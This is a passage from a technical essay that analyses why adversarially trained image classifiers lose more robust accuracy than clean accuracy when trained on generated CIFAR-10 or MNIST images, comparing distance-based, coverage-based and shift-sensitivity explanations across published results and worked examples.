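ARC ranks all seven generative models in the correct order for robust accuracy, which a random ordering would do once in 5,040 tries. FID is off by 1.7 places on average and ranks StyleGAN above DDPM, although DDPM's images give 8.1 points more robust accuracy. Recomputing FID with features from a CIFAR-10 network didn't help, as DDPM then came fourth. Ranking by the average pixel distance from a generated image to its nearest real neighbour was slightly worse, off by 2.0 places on average.

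This is the best evidence for the distance view, and it fits the two measured transfer gaps. DDPM, which has the smallest ARC, had the smaller gap. Gowal and colleagues found the much larger gap with BigGAN, two variants of which have among the largest ARC values here.

Still, ARC ranks the generators correctly but doesn't predict how much their robust accuracy differs. ARC more than triples from StyleGAN to WGAN-ALP, while robust accuracy falls by 1.5 points. Robust accuracy then falls by 9.8 points from WGAN-ALP to DiffCrBigGAN, although ARC rises by only a fifth. The last three generators are within 1.3 points of each other, so retraining the networks could easily change their order.

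FID's failure may also have more to do with labels than with geometry. DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN can't generate images by class, so Sehwag and colleagues labelled their images with a classifier that was 99.0% accurate on CIFAR-10. Images from the other four generators came with labels. Within each of these two groups, FID's ranking has only one error, a swap of two neighbours. The worst errors in the full ranking place WGAN-ALP and E2GAN below BigGAN variants whose labels may be less reliable. The three sets with classifier labels also give the three highest clean accuracies. Relabelling the other four sets with the same classifier would have settled the question, but Sehwag and colleagues didn't do this.

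The ranking is also based on robust accuracy on photographs, not the transfer gap, so a generator could come last just because training on its images produces little robustness on either generated or real images.

On clean accuracy, ARC is off by 0.9 places on average and FID by 2.3. Closeness as measured by ARC is therefore associated with both kinds of accuracy, and somewhat more strongly with robustness. This supports a general link between distance and transfer, but it doesn't explain why the gap is larger for robustness.

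### Faint traces in generated images

Sehwag and colleagues also tried an ordinary discriminator, which faces no attacker and is a much simpler measure than ARC, but it could tell nearly all generated images from real ones. A ResNet-18 was 98.3% accurate on DDPM images and at least 99.6% accurate on images from every GAN. Even a network with four convolutional layers reached 97.0% on DDPM. A clear difference between DDPM and the GANs appeared only when they cut the network to two layers, which scored 59.1% on DDPM and between 92.2% and 99.1% on the GANs.

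Under attack, however, the accuracy of the discriminator for DDPM images falls almost to chance at very small budgets, while the discriminators for the GANs stay accurate at larger ones. So DDPM images carry a recognisable trace, but a tiny perturbation can erase it or forge it on a photograph. The GANs leave traces that are easier to detect and harder to remove.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supply the vocabulary for this. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number. For a two-class problem with labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

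$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second. By this definition, DDPM's trace is a non-robust feature for telling generated images from real ones.

Non-robust features also help with ordinary classification. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 photograph slightly until an ordinary network gave it a different label, then relabelled the photograph to match. To a person, the resulting pictures look mislabelled, such as cats marked "dog". Yet a new network trained on them classified unaltered test photographs well, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

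Ordinary training rewards anything predictive, so networks learn to use such patterns. Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, tracked one ordinary network during training and found that the success rate of attacks rose as its clean accuracy increased from about 60% to 80%, then levelled off. Adversarial training discourages the use of these patterns because an attacker can exploit them.

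This makes it hard to attribute the robust gap to faint artefacts. If a generator gets the broad shapes right and the faint patterns wrong, the errors should most affect the ordinary classifier, which relies on those patterns, and barely affect the adversarially trained one. Clean accuracy would then transfer worse than robustness, but the best available CIFAR-10 figures suggest the opposite.

More robust differences between generated and real images, the kind that raise ARC, are a better candidate for explaining the gap, and GAN images have plenty of them. DDPM images seem to have few, yet the DDPM-trained network of Gowal and colleagues lost 5.74 points. Such differences might still explain that loss, because discriminator accuracy is an average. Suppose 5% of photographs have nothing similar among the generated images, and the rest match perfectly. The best robust discriminator would then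 score 52.5%, barely above chance, but those photographs could account for most of a 5-point gap.

Robust and non-robust features are also less distinct than this argument requires. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people can see, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of a dataset. If so, a generator that blurred whiskers would damage both kinds of feature.

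Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, retested another part of the 2019 work, a version of CIFAR-10 meant to contain only robust features. They found that it still contained non-robust features, and ordinary training on it gave 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They also found many adversarial examples that exploit no feature of the data, only blind spots of one particular network. These examples rarely fool copies trained from a different random start, and in one test, routine changes such as small crops and rotations restored the correct label about 86% of the time. Adversarial training protects against blind spots too, so part of what it teaches doesn't depend on which features the images contain. Comparing real and generated images can't explain that part by itself.

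### What a small distance leaves open

The theorem limits an average, but robust accuracy is the share of images whose distance from the nearest error exceeds the attack budget. Suppose that distance is 9/255 for every generated image and 7/255 for every photograph. Clean accuracy is 100% on both, and average robustness differs by only 2/255. At a budget of 8/255, though, robust accuracy is 100% on generated images and 0% on photographs.

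That example favors the distance view because a small shift ruins robust accuracy and leaves clean accuracy alone, but the theorem also permits the reverse. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) measured how far accuracy can fall when an adversary may shift a whole set of images, subject only to a limit on the average distance. Among other classifiers, they tested the ResNet-18 that Sehwag and colleagues trained with DDPM images. Its accuracy fell from 84.59% on clean images to 55.54% when each image could move by at most 8/255, and to 12.89% when only the average distance was limited to 8/255.

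The difference comes from how the adversary allocates the distance it is allowed. It leaves images that the classifier already gets wrong unchanged and pushes others just across the decision boundary, starting with those that need the smallest change. The resulting images are at an average distance of only 8/255 from the test photographs, but this classifier's clean accuracy on them is more than 70 points lower. A generator doesn't choose its errors to hurt a particular classifier, so the shifts that occur in practice should be far milder. But that would mean the loss of accuracy depends on the kind of shift, which distance doesn't describe.

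*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) takes this further for clean accuracy, in two-class problems without adversarial attacks where real and generated images follow the same labelling rule. If the generator covers the whole real distribution, and no region is too much rarer among generated images than among real ones, the usual learning guarantees still hold for training on generated images. The paper's other results concern real images that the generator doesn't cover.

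If the generator assigns zero probability to some region of real images, a sufficiently flexible network can be almost perfect on generated images and almost as wrong as possible in that region. If the generator misses the entire real distribution, the network can be wrong almost everywhere on real images. No amount of generated data can reveal these errors, because the generator produces no images where they occur.

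Generated images can miss the entire distribution of real ones and still lie extremely close to it. Suppose every colour value in every photograph is even, and every colour value in every generated image is odd. Each photograph could have a generated twin that differs by only 1/255 in each value, yet the two sets would share no image. A network that answered correctly only when it found odd values would be right on every generated image and wrong on every photograph. The guarantee can therefore fail however small the Wasserstein distance is.

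This odd-and-even example somewhat resembles what Sehwag and colleagues saw with DDPM. Odunlami and colleagues note that two distributions are fully separate exactly when a perfect discriminator exists. An ordinary discriminator was nearly perfect on DDPM images, but a small perturbation made it fail.

What rescues the guarantee is smoothness. A Lipschitz condition caps how quickly a network's score can change as the image changes. Let f be the network's score, whose sign gives the predicted class, and L_f the cap. Let f* be the corresponding true score, with cap L*. Around every generated image that the network classifies as well as possible, draw a ball of radius

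$$r(x)=\min\left\{\frac{|f(x)|}{L_f},\ \frac{|f^*(x)|}{L^*}\right\}$$

Inside the ball, neither the network's answer nor the best answer can flip. For instance, if the score is 3 and can change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the prediction cannot flip within 3 units. Odunlami and colleagues prove that the network's error on real images exceeds the unavoidable minimum by at most the probability that a real image falls outside all the balls. This bound can be small even if real and generated images don't overlap at all, as long as the balls cover most of the real images.

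A second theorem brings the distance back. Under a similar smoothness condition, the extra error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\text{approximation error}+\text{sampling error}+L\cdot W_1}$$

where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance and L grows with the cap on the network's score. So distance counts only in combination with how abruptly the network can change its mind. Forcing L down isn't free, because a very smooth network may fit the task poorly, which raises the approximation error.

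These theorems are about clean accuracy, but the balls are regions where a prediction can't change, and adversarial training is meant to create such regions around its training images. A photograph 3/255 away from a generated image with a safe radius of 8/255 still gets the right label, with 5/255 of protection left. Probably the best distance-based explanation of the asymmetry is that the shift to real images reduces robustness first and lowers clean accuracy only when no robustness is left.

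To see whether the worst case can occur with modern generators, Odunlami and colleagues took 10,400 ImageNet photographs from eight classes, four of big cats and four of bears. A vision-language model captioned each photograph, and four generators turned the captions back into images. FLUX.2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image recreated the full set, while HunyuanImage 3.0 made only 1,000 images because it was so expensive to run. This gave 32,200 generated images. A discriminator separated them from the real photographs with very high accuracy, even though many look photorealistic.

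They then trained a classifier on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error was 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. Testing it on generated images alone would not have revealed this failure.

Odunlami and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would train such a classifier by accident, since it had to be trained on photographs with wrong labels. It also has to distinguish real images from generated ones to mislabel only the real ones, so it needs a trace like those that discriminators find. If that trace is as fragile as DDPM's, a classifier that is robust on generated images should be unable to mislabel photographs this way, because it must give the same label to a generated image and any photograph of the same class within its safe radius. Odunlami and colleagues didn't train any robust classifiers, so this remains an inference.

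Ordinary training transferred much better. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks from 14 families on generated images only. For each generator, networks with lower error on generated images also tended to have lower error on photographs, with a squared correlation as high as 0.92, for Qwen-Image. This doesn't show that nothing was lost, since a strong correlation is compatible with a large constant gap. Because the two kinds of image seem almost entirely separate, the researchers attribute the transfer to the built-in tendencies of neural networks, though they regard the reason as an open question.

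Their simplest experiment may be the hardest to reconcile with the distance view because, at least in two dimensions, the direction of the shift in the generated data mattered as much as its size. They started with identical real and generated distributions, both flat disks of points with a straight boundary between two classes, and then moved the generated disk away. When it moved across the boundary, one class disappeared from the training set and error on real points rose almost to the level of guessing. When it moved along the boundary, both classes stayed in the training set, and many networks still did far better than guessing even after the disks no longer overlapped.

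## The view that robustness is learned only near the training images

Adversarial training perturbs only the training images, so it doesn't directly make a classifier robust around other images. The classifier could be robust close to its training images and fragile elsewhere, while still labelling almost all unaltered images correctly. On this view, the classifier resists attacks on a photograph if enough training images lie close to it, and the average distance between generated and real images matters much less.

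### A classifier that is accurate everywhere but robust only in places

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, wrote down such a classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Take an ordinary classifier f_clean that is accurate but easy to attack, and training images x₁ to x_N with labels y₁ to y_N. Assume that images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart. Then define:

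$$f(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of a training image } x_i\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This classifier gets nearly all unaltered images right. It is perfectly robust on its training images, because no allowed perturbation can move an image outside the ball of radius ε around it. On a new image far from every ball, it is exactly as vulnerable to perturbations as f_clean.

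Such a classifier can also be relatively small. Li and Li prove that adding the balls to an accurate network takes roughly N × D extra weights, where D is the number of values in an image. In the worst case, a classifier that is robust on new images too can need a number of weights that grows exponentially with D. Photographs may require far fewer, but the result gives a reason why training might produce only local robustness.

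In a simplified model, they prove that adversarial training does produce a network that is robust only near its training images. Each image consists of patches. One patch carries a signal that reveals the class, and the others contain random noise. The attacker can change only the signal patch, but can erase nearly all of the signal. A two-layer network first learns part of the signal, then stalls because the attack leaves so little of it to learn from, and starts to memorise the noise in each training image instead. The network labels new images correctly because they contain the same signal, but their noise is different, so it fails on at least about half of them under attack. In a simulation with 20 training images, robust accuracy was 100% on the training images and 17.5% on test images, while clean accuracy on the test images was 98.5%. Much of the drop in robust accuracy is probably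 due to the attacker being able to erase almost everything that training and test images share.

Real networks have enough capacity to memorise. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that networks can fit adversarial examples of training images even when the labels are completely random. Random labels leave no pattern to learn, so this robustness has to be tied to individual images. In Li and Li's CIFAR-10 experiments, the widest network reached 99.57% robust accuracy on its training images, whereas adversarial training usually gives about 50% on test photographs.

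Geometric results also support this view. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved that adversarial training in balls around the data uses samples inefficiently. If real images form a thin sheet in the much larger space of all possible pixel values, a robust classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of that sheet. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) shows that balls around the training images often fill a vanishingly small share of this region. However, this result describes only where training places its adversarial examples. Networks clearly generalise somewhat beyond the balls, because otherwise robust accuracy on test photographs would be close to zero.

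Held-out generated images come from the same source as the training images, so they probably lie closer to their nearest training images than photographs do. The difference should be largest for a generator with little variety, whose held-out images nearly repeat its training images. The BigGAN-trained network fits this pattern, with about 95% robust accuracy on BigGAN images and 43% on photographs.

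### Attacks succeed more often on distant test images

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, looked for this pattern in real data. (They are not the group that introduced TRADES.) They passed each test image x through a network, took its features h(x) from a late layer, and averaged the distance to the k training images with the most similar features:

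$$D(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|h(x)-h(x_{(i)})\big\|_2,\qquad k=5$$

They tested the adversarially trained networks that Mądry and colleagues had released for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They also trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. They attacked only images that the network had labelled correctly, so the results don't just reflect the network misclassifying distant images even without an attack.

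On all three datasets, attacks tended to succeed more often as D increased, whether the features came from an ordinary network or a robust one. Zhang and colleagues also found this trend on German traffic signs and on a CIFAR-10 network trained by a method that gives mathematical guarantees of robustness on the training images.

This is only a correlation, and the distance may be a proxy for something else. On CIFAR-10, the trend looked much the same with 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours instead of five. A thousand images is a fifth of a CIFAR-10 class, so the average distance to that many measures how typical an image is, and is a poor measure of whether any training image lies close to it. Unusual images may well be easier to attack for other reasons, such as lying nearer to the decision boundary.

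Zhang and colleagues also compared whole datasets by estimating the divergence between training and test images, and found that attacks succeeded more often where the divergence was larger:

| Dataset | Divergence, robust features | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Budget (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.046 | 6.4% | 86.1% | 0.1 |
| MNIST | 0.119 | 9.7% | 98.2% | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 37.9% | 87.0% | 0.03 |

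They conclude that Fashion-MNIST is easier to defend than MNIST because its data are more concentrated. This is hard to accept because the attacker could change each Fashion-MNIST pixel by only a third as much as each MNIST pixel. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) reports 65.3% robust accuracy for a Fashion-MNIST network trained and attacked with the MNIST settings. The usual figure for MNIST is around 89%.

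### Rescaled digits

The better evidence in the paper by Zhang and colleagues is an experiment that changes the test images. With black as −0.5 and white as 0.5, they replaced every pixel value x by

$$x'=\alpha x+\beta$$

An α below 1 lowers the contrast, and a positive β makes the image lighter. With α = 0.9 and β = 0, black turns very slightly grey and white very slightly duller, and the digit is as readable as before. They then attacked the altered digits without retraining the network:

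| α | β | Clean accuracy | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, budget 0.3 × α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.70% | 9.70% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 75.20% | 15.20% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.50% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 94.85% | 52.30% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 98.5% | 99.55% | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 98.4% | 98.60% | 82.45% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The last column uses a stricter criterion. Lowering the contrast brings black and white closer together, so a perturbation of 0.3 becomes larger relative to the digit. Multiplying the budget by α corrects for this.

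The correction matters a lot in the mildest case. At α = 0.9 and β = 0, the success rates imply that robust accuracy falls from about 89% to 24% with the original budget but only to 83% with the smaller one, so it would be misleading to quote the jump in attack success from 9.7% to 75.2% without the correction. But robustness can collapse under the smaller budget too. Adding β = 0.05 leaves white pixels unchanged and makes black ones slightly lighter, and attacks then succeed on 82.5% of digits.

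Few small examples show so clearly that a shift can reduce robustness while barely affecting clean accuracy, which here changes by at most 0.3 points. The digits, labels and network all stay the same, and two numbers describe the whole shift. Generated images, by contrast, may have wrong labels, may be easier or harder than photographs, and differ from them in ways nobody can fully list.

Rescaled digits aren't inherently harder to defend, either. Ding and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits rescaled by factors of 0.93 to 0.97 and got robust accuracy of about 95% on digits rescaled the same way. Those factors are milder than 0.9, but on a purely black-and-white version of MNIST, Ding and colleagues still got 98.5% with a factor as low as 0.79. The network that Zhang and colleagues attacked seems to have failed because it had never trained on such images.

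Other networks also became easier to attack. On Fashion-MNIST, setting α = 0.9 and β = 0.05 raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 62.6%, or 56.0% by the stricter criterion, while clean accuracy stayed at about 86%. Zhang and colleagues also attacked an MNIST network with guaranteed robustness on its training images, using a budget of 0.1. The same change raised the success rate on that network from 2.15% to 86.35%.

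### Why feature distance misses the failure

If robustness fades with distance from the training images, the rescaled digits should be further from those images than the original digits are. Zhang and colleagues checked this at α = 0.7 and β = 0, where 98.6% of attacks succeeded, and found that the distribution of D barely changed. The difference was too small for them to detect the altered images reliably. D therefore doesn't explain the paper's most dramatic failure, although it does track failures among ordinary test images.

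The pixel values probably explain why Zhang and colleagues' attack on a robust MNIST network worked. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST networks, including the one Zhang and colleagues later attacked, they found that the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three scaled the image and set everything below some threshold to zero. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes similar filters in a separately trained network.

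Thresholds work well on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are black or white. An attacker can lighten a black pixel by 0.3, but if the result is still below the threshold, the later layers receive the same zero as before. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports that the adversarially trained network did not do much better than rounding each pixel to black or white.

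A threshold tuned to pure black and a budget of 0.3 should fail once black pixels are lightened. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, rescaling raises black to 0.5 − 0.5α + β, and the attacker can then add the whole budget. Across all the MNIST results in the table above, whichever criterion they come from, the attack success rate never falls as the sum of these two values rises. Attacks succeed on 9.7% of digits when a black pixel can reach 0.30, 15.2% at 0.32, 52.3% at 0.34, 75.2% at 0.35 and about 94% at 0.40. Neither paper makes this calculation, and it doesn't prove that the thresholds are the cause, but feature distance explains none of this pattern. The general weakness was already known, since *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) lists adding a constant to all pixels among the ways to defeat this network.

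The failure is still local in a sense, because training set the thresholds only as high as the training images required. But the relevant closeness is in pixel values, which late-layer features reflect poorly. In a robust network, the thresholds remove most of the difference between black and nearly black before the late layers.

The rescaled digits are also less of a problem for the average-distance view than they first appear. At α = 0.9 and β = 0, no pixel moves by more than 0.05. Any digit that withstood every perturbation of 0.3 must still withstand every perturbation of 0.25 after rescaling, because the two changes together stay within 0.3. Robust accuracy collapsed because rescaling took most of the digits from slightly more robust than the perturbation budget required to slightly less, but average robustness can have fallen by no more than 0.05.

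It is uncertain how much of this carries over to CIFAR-10, because its pixels take values across the whole range and thresholds can't remove perturbations in the same way. The digits show that this kind of failure is possible, but the mechanism is probably specific to MNIST and similar datasets.

### What a generator would have to cover

For generated images, Gowal and colleagues turned the idea of coverage into a theorem. They asked when a classifier trained adversarially on generated images would be as robust on real ones as a classifier trained on the real distribution itself. They assume that no two realistic images with different labels lie within the perturbation budget of each other, and state four conditions:

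1. Accurate labels: the ordinary classifier that labels the generated images is right on every realistic image.
2. Accurate distribution: the generator produces each kind of realistic image exactly as often as it occurs in reality.
3. No accidental adversarial examples: the generator never produces an image that is within the budget of a realistic image but gets a different label from it.
4. Sufficient coverage: every region of realistic images, however small, has some chance of being sampled.

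Their first proposition is that, for classifiers with limited capacity, accurate labels and an accurate distribution are sufficient, because training on generated images then becomes the same problem as training on real ones.

The second proposition applies to classifiers with unlimited capacity, and replaces the requirement of an accurate distribution with the last two conditions. Without accidental adversarial examples, no two labels conflict inside a ball, so training can reduce the error under attack to zero on generated images. Because those images reach every region of realistic images, the error must be zero there too. The generator can produce far too many of one kind of image and far too few of another, or even mostly nonsense, as long as it leaves out no region of realistic images.

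This is the near-training view in its purest form, and it depends heavily on the number of generated images being unlimited. Even if a region has some chance of being sampled, it might take more images than anyone could generate before one lands in it.

To see how far actual generators fall short, Gowal and colleagues extended their nearest-neighbour check. For each of 10,000 generated images, they found the closest training photograph and the closest test photograph, then counted how many different photographs came up. They call this coverage. Even a perfect generator wouldn't score 100%, because several images often share a neighbour. Real CIFAR-10 training photographs cover 52.3% of the test set. The robust accuracies are for a WRN-28-10 trained on photographs and a million generated images, mixed in the best proportion for each generator:

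| Generator | Nearest neighbour is another generated image | Coverage of training photographs | Coverage of test photographs | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 99.65% | 12.36% | 12.24% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 75.89% | 34.20% | 33.76% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 70.22% | 38.86% | 39.06% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 44.65% | 50.16% | 48.29% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
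| DDPM | 41.54% | 49.07% | 49.10% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images into a short code and reconstruct them. The Gaussian fit is a much cruder model.

The five generators rank in the same order by coverage of test photographs as by robust accuracy. FID puts StyleGAN2 ahead of DDPM, although DDPM's images give 2.6 points more robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues point out that a generator that memorised the training set would get an almost perfect FID while adding nothing new. They see slight signs of memorisation in StyleGAN2, whose images are nearest to training photographs a little more often than to test photographs.

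The case for coverage over FID is weaker than the ranking suggests. StyleGAN2 covers 48.3% of the test photographs and DDPM 49.1%, but StyleGAN2 covers more of the training photographs. With 10,000 images, differences of about one point could easily be due to chance, and so could the signs of memorisation. The two models differ clearly only in the share of images whose nearest neighbour is another generated image. Sehwag and colleagues' discriminator-based measure differed by a factor of five between DDPM and the original StyleGAN, so this pair arguably supports the distance view. At the other end of the table, VDVAE has nearly three times the coverage of the Gaussian fit but gains only 0.14 points.

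Ordinary data augmentation fits the view better. Mixup, which blends pairs of training photographs, has an FID of 7.71, much better than BigGAN's, but 90% of its images are closest to a training photograph and only 4% to a test photograph. Earlier work had found that mixup doesn't improve robust accuracy beyond what early stopping gives, so images this close to the training set add little robustness elsewhere.

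### Blurry images that help

For the Gaussian fit in the table, Gowal and colleagues compressed each of the 5,000 training photographs per class to 200 numbers and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to each class. They then drew 100,000 random points per class and turned them back into images, which were diverse but extremely blurry.

Adding a million generated images to the real images raised robust accuracy from 54.44% to 55.37%, a gain of 0.93 points. Every mixture with between 50% and 90% real images helped. The gain is more than twice the 0.39-point spread between runs, so it is probably real, although picking the best of several mixtures slightly inflates it.

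Gowal and colleagues explain this by their second proposition, that random images that reach enough of the space can help even when they look nothing like photographs. This is hard to accept as the full explanation, because their own table shows that only about one Gaussian image in 290 has a photograph as its nearest neighbour. Strictly speaking, the images don't meet the coverage condition either, because 200 numbers per image can describe only a thin slice of a 3,072-dimensional space. A million varied images might also help by making the training photographs harder to memorise.

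They tested the role of capacity more directly by using BigGAN images in place of real ones. The training set was 99% Gaussian images and 1% BigGAN images, and the test set was unseen BigGAN images. As they increased the number of BigGAN classes in the training set from none to ten, large networks gained much more robustness than small ones. With all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million weights was 17.4 points more robust than a ResNet-18. This supports the claim that a large network can make up for a poor generator if coverage is good. It doesn't help explain the difference between clean and robust accuracy, because a network that has never seen a class will also misclassify its unaltered images.

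### Similar training images without robustness

In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) report the result that is hardest to reconcile with this view. They studied unusual images in the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. They counted a training image as unusual if leaving it out of ordinary training made the network much less likely to label it correctly, and about 40% of the training set met this test. They then collected the test images whose correct classification depended on one of these unusual training images. The two images in each pair belong to the same class and typically look alike, so these test images do have a similar image in the training set.

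During adversarial training, clean accuracy on these test images gradually rose to about 40%. Robust accuracy stayed at around 10% throughout, even though the larger of two networks became almost perfectly robust on the unusual training images. One similar training image was often enough for a network to classify a test image correctly, but not enough to keep it correct under attack.

Xu and colleagues also found effects that weren't local. Including the unusual images in a ResNet-18's training set lowered its robust accuracy on typical test images from 52% to 44%, and its clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. They suggest that some unusual images resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple, and blur the distinction between the two classes. In the classifier that Li and Li constructed, a training image affects nothing outside its own ball, so real networks must be doing something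 more complicated.

The view is consistent with the first result if "near" means that a photograph has many training images around it, not just one. Xu and colleagues lean towards this reading, treating each rare kind of image as a tiny dataset with far too few examples for robustness. This would also plausibly explain why the two gaps differ, since robustness would need many nearby training images where clean accuracy needs only a few.

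### Where the two views disagree

The near-training view and the average-distance view often predict the same thing, since a generator whose images are far from photographs will usually leave many photographs without generated neighbours. Their predictions differ when a generator makes every kind of image but in the wrong proportions. Suppose it makes every kind of cat, but nine in ten are black. The conditional Wasserstein distance is then large, because many generated black cats must be paired with photographs of tabbies. But with enough samples, each photographed tabby still has plenty of generated neighbours, so the near-training view predicts little loss of robustness.

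The two views also differ on the value of more generated images. Sampling more from the same generator doesn't change the distance between its distribution and the real one, so it doesn't change the limit that this distance places on the transfer gap. If robustness depends on having training images nearby, the gap should shrink as new samples fill in sparse areas, at least until the only photographs without close neighbours are ones the generator never comes close to.

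Only the near-training view predicts which photographs will fail. The natural test would be to repeat the analysis of Zhang and colleagues on a classifier trained only on generated images, measuring how far each photograph and each held-out generated image lies from the training set. If photographs and generated images at the same distance were equally easy to attack, a lack of nearby training images could account for the whole gap in robustness. If photographs were still easier to attack, something else would have to explain the rest. A recent network would be best, because Zhang and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 network from 2017, trained on 50,000 photographs. Current networks train on millions of generated images, which may leave far fewer areas without training images.

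## The view that robust accuracy is more sensitive to any shift

A third explanation is that robust accuracy should transfer less readily than clean accuracy under almost any small shift, whether the training images came from a generator or a different camera. Robust accuracy requires a margin of ε from the decision boundary, so a small shift can bring many photographs within ε of the boundary without moving any across it.

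### An inequality for paired images

Suppose every photograph is paired with a generated image of the same class, and no colour value differs by more than d between the two. Suppose also that each generated image appears in these pairs as often as the generator produces it. Let R(ε) be robust accuracy at budget ε, so R(0) is clean accuracy.

1. Take a photograph whose partner the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of up to ε + d.
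2. Let an attacker change the photograph by at most ε.
3. The result differs from the partner by at most ε + d.
4. The classifier therefore still gives the partner's label, which is also the photograph's correct label.

The share of photographs with such a partner is the generated images' robust accuracy at ε + d. This gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, and setting ε to zero gives one on clean accuracy:

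$$R_{\text{real}}(\varepsilon)\ \ge\ R_{\text{gen}}(\varepsilon+d) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{real}}\ \ge\ R_{\text{gen}}(d)$$

If d is 2/255, the classifier only has to withstand changes of 2/255 on generated images to classify clean photographs accurately. Adversarial training at the usual budget is easily enough for that. To be robust at 8/255 on photographs, the classifier has to withstand changes of 10/255 on generated images, which are larger than those used in training. If a share q of the photographs has no partner within d, both limits fall by q.

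*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proved the clean-accuracy half for a different purpose. It studied an attacker who slightly alters correctly labelled training images so that a network trained on them fails on normal ones. If no image changes by more than ε, the network's error on normal images can't exceed its error under attack on the altered images, so adversarial training on the altered images protects clean accuracy. In tests on CIFAR-10, SVHN and part of ImageNet, this training recovered much of the lost accuracy.

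The pairing condition amounts to a limit on the ∞-Wasserstein distance. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) informally describes this as turning one distribution into another by moving each point at most a fixed distance. The condition is stricter than a limit on the conditional Wasserstein distance of Sehwag and colleagues, which restricts only the average move, but it supports a conclusion about robust accuracy as well as average robustness.

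A lemma in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) shows that the expected loss under an attack of size ε equals the worst expected loss over all distributions within distance ε of the original. Robust accuracy at ε is thus the clean accuracy that remains after the worst shift of size ε. Tightening the inequality therefore requires knowing more about the shift than its size.

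### A one-dimensional example

A simple example has two classes of points on a line. Each class follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, one centred at −2 and the other at +2. The classifier's boundary is at 0, and the attacker can move a point by ε = 1. These points represent generated images. For real images, both centres are 0.5 closer to the boundary, and the classifier is unchanged.

| | Generated | Real | Loss |
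|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 97.7% | 93.3% | 4.4 points |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 points |

Clean accuracy is the share of each bell curve on the correct side of 0, and robust accuracy is the share on the correct side by more than 1. Before the shift, the cut-off for clean accuracy is two standard deviations from the curve's centre, and the cut-off for robust accuracy is one. Points are about 4.5 times as dense at the robust cut-off, so the same shift moves more points past it. With d = 0.5, both inequalities become equalities in this example.

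A shift of 0.5, which is a quarter of the way to the boundary, can come from tiny changes in high dimensions, so two sets of images can differ by this much and still look alike. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a classifier that averages d weak, independent features, each with standard deviation 1 and a mean of only η in the direction of the correct class. If η is 3/√d, the average is right more than 99% of the time. With 3,072 features, η is about 0.054, and a change of just 0.009 in every feature moves the average by half its standard deviation. An attacker who can change each feature by 2η can reverse all their means, which leaves less than 1% accuracy. Pixels in photographs are far from independent, so the effect there should be weaker.

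If distances to the boundary also follow a bell curve, the same arithmetic roughly predicts the clean gaps that would accompany the robust gaps Gowal and colleagues measured. On DDPM images, the fall in robust accuracy from 64.17% to 58.43% corresponds to a shift of 0.15 standard deviations. If clean accuracy on the generated images was 90%, that shift would lower it to about 87%, a clean gap of 3 points. The BigGAN figures correspond to a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, which would lower a clean accuracy of 99% to about 70%. The 90% and 99% are guesses, but in both cases the robust gap is roughly twice the predicted clean gap.

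### When the asymmetry shrinks or reverses

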